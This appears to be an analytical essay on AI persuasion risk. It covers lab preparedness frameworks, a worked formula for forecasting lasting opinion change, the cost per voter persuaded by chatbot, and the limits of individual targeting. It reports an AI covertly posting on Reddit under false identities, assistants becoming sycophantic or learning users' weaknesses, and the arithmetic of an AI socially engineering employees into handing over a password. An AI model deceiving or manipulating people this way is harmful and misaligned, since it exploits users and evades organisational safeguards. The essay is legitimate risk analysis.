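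A risk is tracked only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. To count as severe, a harm must kill or gravely injure people in the thousands, or cause economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. A shift of a few percentage points in an election would rarely qualify, regardless of its effect on democracy.

Manipulation reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It defines tiers of increasingly dangerous capabilities for the other three but not for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company believes monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. In August 2026,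 OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Monitoring makes sense for influence operations because no test before release can show how many people an operation will reach. But a randomized experiment can measure a model's average persuasiveness before release, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for several models. Monitoring shows a company what its chatbot wrote but not what readers came to believe, and it doesn't cover open models that people run on their own computers.

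### Breaking a forecast into parts

A forecast of how many opinions an AI will change combines several quantities:

lasting changes = people reached × share who engage × (average effect + gain from targeting and tailoring) × share of the effect that lasts

The average effect here is the net percentage of people who change their position, among those who engage. The following example is illustrative. Suppose a chatbot campaign reaches 1,000,000 people, 5% of them have a conversation, the conversations raise support by 10 points, and 40% of that effect remains on election day:

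1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 2,000

The campaign changes 2,360 opinions if better targeting adds 1.8 points to the average effect, and 4,000 if the share of people who engage doubles instead.

An engagement rate of 5% is generous. In the Wisconsin texting campaign, under 1% of recipients replied, and Tadepalli cites a midterm campaign in which 1.7% did. At 1% engagement, the total falls from 2,000 changed opinions to 400. The lasting share could also be lower. In the experiments that compared AI with expert debaters, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after 5 to 10 months, which would leave about 750 changed opinions even at 5% engagement.

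The gain of 1.8 points is roughly what the earlier formula for a persuasion score gives when a campaign contacts only the top tenth of its list and the effect rises by 1 point for each standard deviation of the score. The million people would therefore have to be the best tenth of a list of ten million. If messages are cheap enough for the campaign to contact all ten million, it changes 20,000 opinions without targeting. Targeting could then help only by leaving out people whom the message repels. Cheap AI contact therefore makes knowing whom to contact less valuable, unless something else, such as a platform's limits on spam, restricts how many people a campaign can reach.

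### When individual modelling would dominate

The next table keeps the same reach, engagement and lasting share, but varies the average effect and the gain from targeting.

| Average effect (points) | Gain from targeting (points) | Opinions changed without targeting | With targeting | With engagement doubled instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2,000 | 2,360 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 400 | 760 | 800 |
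| 0.58 | 1.8 | 116 | 476 | 232 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |

Targeting helps more than doubling engagement whenever its gain is larger than the average effect. In the third row, which uses the average effect of visits and calls late in a general election, targeting with a modest score quadruples the result. Individual modelling is therefore most valuable to a campaign whose messages hardly work. If AI makes messages much more persuasive for everyone, the same gain in points matters less, although the gain might grow with the average.

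With a strong message, individual modelling dominates only if the gain is very large, as in the last row. For a campaign to gain 20 points by contacting the top tenth of the list, the message's effect would have to rise by about 11 points per standard deviation of the score, nearly four times the slope in Nickerson and Rogers's generous example. Suppose the message raises support from 45% to 55%. The score would need a correlation of 0.38 with individual effects if the message repels nobody, but only about 0.11 if it repels as many people as those percentages allow.

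Tailoring has so far added less than this. In the largest test, information about the person made AI conversations about 5% more persuasive, which would add about 100 changed opinions to the original 2,000.

Data about individuals might do more to raise engagement than to change minds. A system can repeatedly test which messages Ana replies to, as it can test email subject lines. An optimizer that learned when Ana answers messages and what she likes to talk about could double its chance of starting a conversation with her, even if it learned nothing about what would change her mind.

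### The cost of persuading a voter by chatbot

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* combines reach and persuasion in one estimate. In its first experiment, with 5,198 people, some participants talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher. The conversation and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and the effect of each had shrunk to about 5 points a month later.

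The researchers then tried to find people willing to talk to a chatbot outside the experiment. The table shows the cost of each method, assuming every conversation has the lasting effect of 5 points.

| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with an offer of $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research | $2.39 | $48 |

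Persuading a voter with video advertisements on YouTube costs about $100, by one estimate. Advertisers can easily buy more video views, but few people accept an invitation to talk to a chatbot. The paid offer reached 8,253 people, and only 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Recruiting all of the roughly 110,000 active American users of Prolific, a survey platform, would produce only about 5,500 votes.

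The comparison favours the chatbot because the researchers discounted only the video's effect. They asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would carry over to real life. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%. With the median, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14%, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530. People who choose to talk to a chatbot are probably more attentive than people waiting for an advertisement to end, so the chatbot's effect may shrink less. Whether the chatbot is cheaper than the video depends on how much less, which is unknown.

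Newer models have improved the chatbot's results in this comparison. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, conversations about the same tuition policy raised support by 20 points. If the same proportion of that effect lasted, the cost would fall from $48–$74 to $31–$48. This improvement didn't require predicting who would respond, and it didn't make people more likely to accept the invitation.

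### Why unknown individual effects don't make AI weak

AI persuasion can have a large average effect even though nobody can identify the effect of a message on one person. The AI that beat champion debaters followed the same instruction with everyone, and its developers could improve it by comparing averages.

Very strong persuasion would make individual effects easier to identify. When a message raises support from 46% to 48%, the share of people it persuades can be anywhere from 2% to 48%. If a far better message raised support from 46% to 98%, that share would have to be between 52% and 54%, because only 2% would still not support it. A persuasion score would then be of little use, since the same message would work on almost everyone who didn't already agree.

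The sceptic's argument is stronger against the claim that detailed data about a person will make AI much more persuasive. That claim requires people to differ greatly in ways that current models miss, and experiments haven't shown that they do.

The argument can't rule out large gains from individual modelling, because experiments only bound the spread of individual effects. A careful forecast should therefore give such gains some probability, and treat that probability as an assumption rather than a finding.

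### What more data and intelligence would have to find

Proponents of individual modelling often reply that a more capable AI with more data will find the hidden differences. The system that *Persuasion Tools* describes, which learns from millions of similar targets, would have no identification problem, because it would be estimating conditional averages and could do so well with enough randomized conversations. This would produce large gains only if three things are true.

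First, the data must contain features that predict how people respond. A more intelligent AI can find patterns that a human analyst would miss, but it can't find patterns that aren't in the data.

Some useful features are easy to obtain, though. Suppose again that a message raises support from 45% to 55% and repels nobody. Everyone it persuades comes from the 55% who would otherwise say no, so its average effect among them is 18 points. A campaign with a limited number of conversations could raise its average effect per conversation from 10 points to 18 by asking people's opinions first and arguing only with those who disagree. This 8-point gain is much larger than most persuasion scores could offer, and it requires only a support score or one question.

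Second, the system needs outcomes that show what users believe. A user may tell a chatbot that it has a point because she wants to end the conversation. Ratings of how persuasive an argument sounds are also a poor guide to how much it changes minds. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* cites research showing that the two rarely correlate, and criticizes OpenAI's assessment of o1 for relying on such ratings.

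Two tests of GPT-4o on material from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their views gave different results. Linch reports that paid raters placed the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. When researchers in Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post on the forum, it reached the 98th percentile at changing users' minds. But the accounts also used false identities, including that of a rape victim, so the difference may reflect deception as well as the different measures of persuasion.

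Training a system on simulated people is cheaper still, but what it learns may not work on real people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) scored models on how often they changed a simulated voter's vote, and nearly all succeeded more than half the time. OpenAI's o4-mini played the voter in every conversation, so a persuader that practised on it would learn what changes o4-mini's vote, which is useful only as far as real voters react the same way.

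Third, responses must stay stable long enough for the system to learn from them and use what it has learned. More computing power can speed up learning between experiments, but it can't shorten the two months needed to find out whether an effect lasts two months.

An AI could avoid some of these limits by reasoning about people instead of learning only from past responses. A good novelist can guess how a character will take bad news without running an experiment. Such guesses could improve greatly as models improve, but users would still have to check them against randomized results to know which were right.

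### Assistants that know their users for years

A personal AI assistant that someone uses every day might meet all three requirements. Over several years, it would learn about the user's work, family, health and money. If it also managed their shopping and correspondence, it would see what they bought, whom they donated to and which events they attended. Many of its suggestions would be about similar small decisions, so the user's responses might be stable enough for it to learn.

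Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 suggestions to one user and adds a remark such as "most people choose this" to a random half of them. If she accepts about half of all suggestions, the standard error of the remark's effect on her is about 3 points, so the assistant could reliably detect an effect of 9 points. At 20 suggestions a week, it would need about a year. It could learn faster by starting from what worked on similar users. The result is still an average over her decisions and assumes that the remark's effect doesn't fade with repetition, but it would show how one person responds, which no voter file can do.

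Knowing what persuades Ana to buy a kettle may not help an assistant influence her vote. She votes rarely, in secret, and partly out of party loyalty, which doesn't affect her choice of kettle. An assistant's advantage in politics might come mostly from engagement, because she already talks to it every day. The eight-week experiment with a covert persuader shows that daily contact alone doesn't guarantee much influence. But that chatbot didn't learn from its users' reactions, and eight weeks is short compared with the relationships Burtell and Woodside have in mind.

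Such an assistant could also become manipulative without anyone planning it. Linch counts sycophancy as a form of persuasion that training can produce even if the model isn't trying to influence anyone. A company that rewarded its assistant when users accepted its suggestions could end up with one that had learned each user's weaknesses.

An assistant could also be very persuasive in Binder's honest way, because it would know what its user wants and could propose things that suit both her and the company behind it. This works best for purchases and plans, where both sides can gain. In an election, a campaign often wants the vote of someone who has good reasons to vote for another candidate.

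### Persuading a few chosen people

Some of the most worrying scenarios require persuading very few people. An attacker might need one employee to hand over a password, or one official to delay a decision. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* concedes that adults are hard to convert because they already hold competing beliefs, but argues that some can clearly be swayed, citing people with "AI psychosis" who act in the interest of AIs.

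Average effects in elections are weak evidence about such cases. Suppose an AI approaches 500 employees and has a 1% chance of success with each, independently of the others. Its chance of persuading at least one is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.993

A 1-point effect would matter little to a campaign, but it would almost certainly be enough for this attacker to succeed. The effect wouldn't need to last either, because the employee has to act only once. The AI could also spend weeks on one person, whereas most experiments allow a few minutes.

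On the other hand, people guard passwords more carefully than opinions about tuition fees, and they may report failed attempts. If each approach has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance that the target reports it, the attacker succeeds before the first report only about 17% of the time. Predicting individual responses would be very useful here, because if the attacker could pick out enough employees who had a 10% chance of giving in and were no more likely to report the approach, the chance of succeeding before the first report would rise to about 67%.

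But data are also scarcest there. Five hundred approaches with a 1% success rate produce about five successes, far too few to learn who gives in. An attacker would need records from other organizations, perhaps from large-scale fraud, and the people in those records may differ from its targets. Organizations can also defend themselves without predicting who will give in, for example by requiring two people to approve any sensitive action.

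OpenAI's Preparedness Framework touches on this kind of persuasion under "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long plan without human direction, which it lists as a risk that needs research. Its definition includes successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information. Measuring how often a model gets a wary person to do one specific thing, and how often it gets caught, would be a more relevant test of that risk than a survey of voters.
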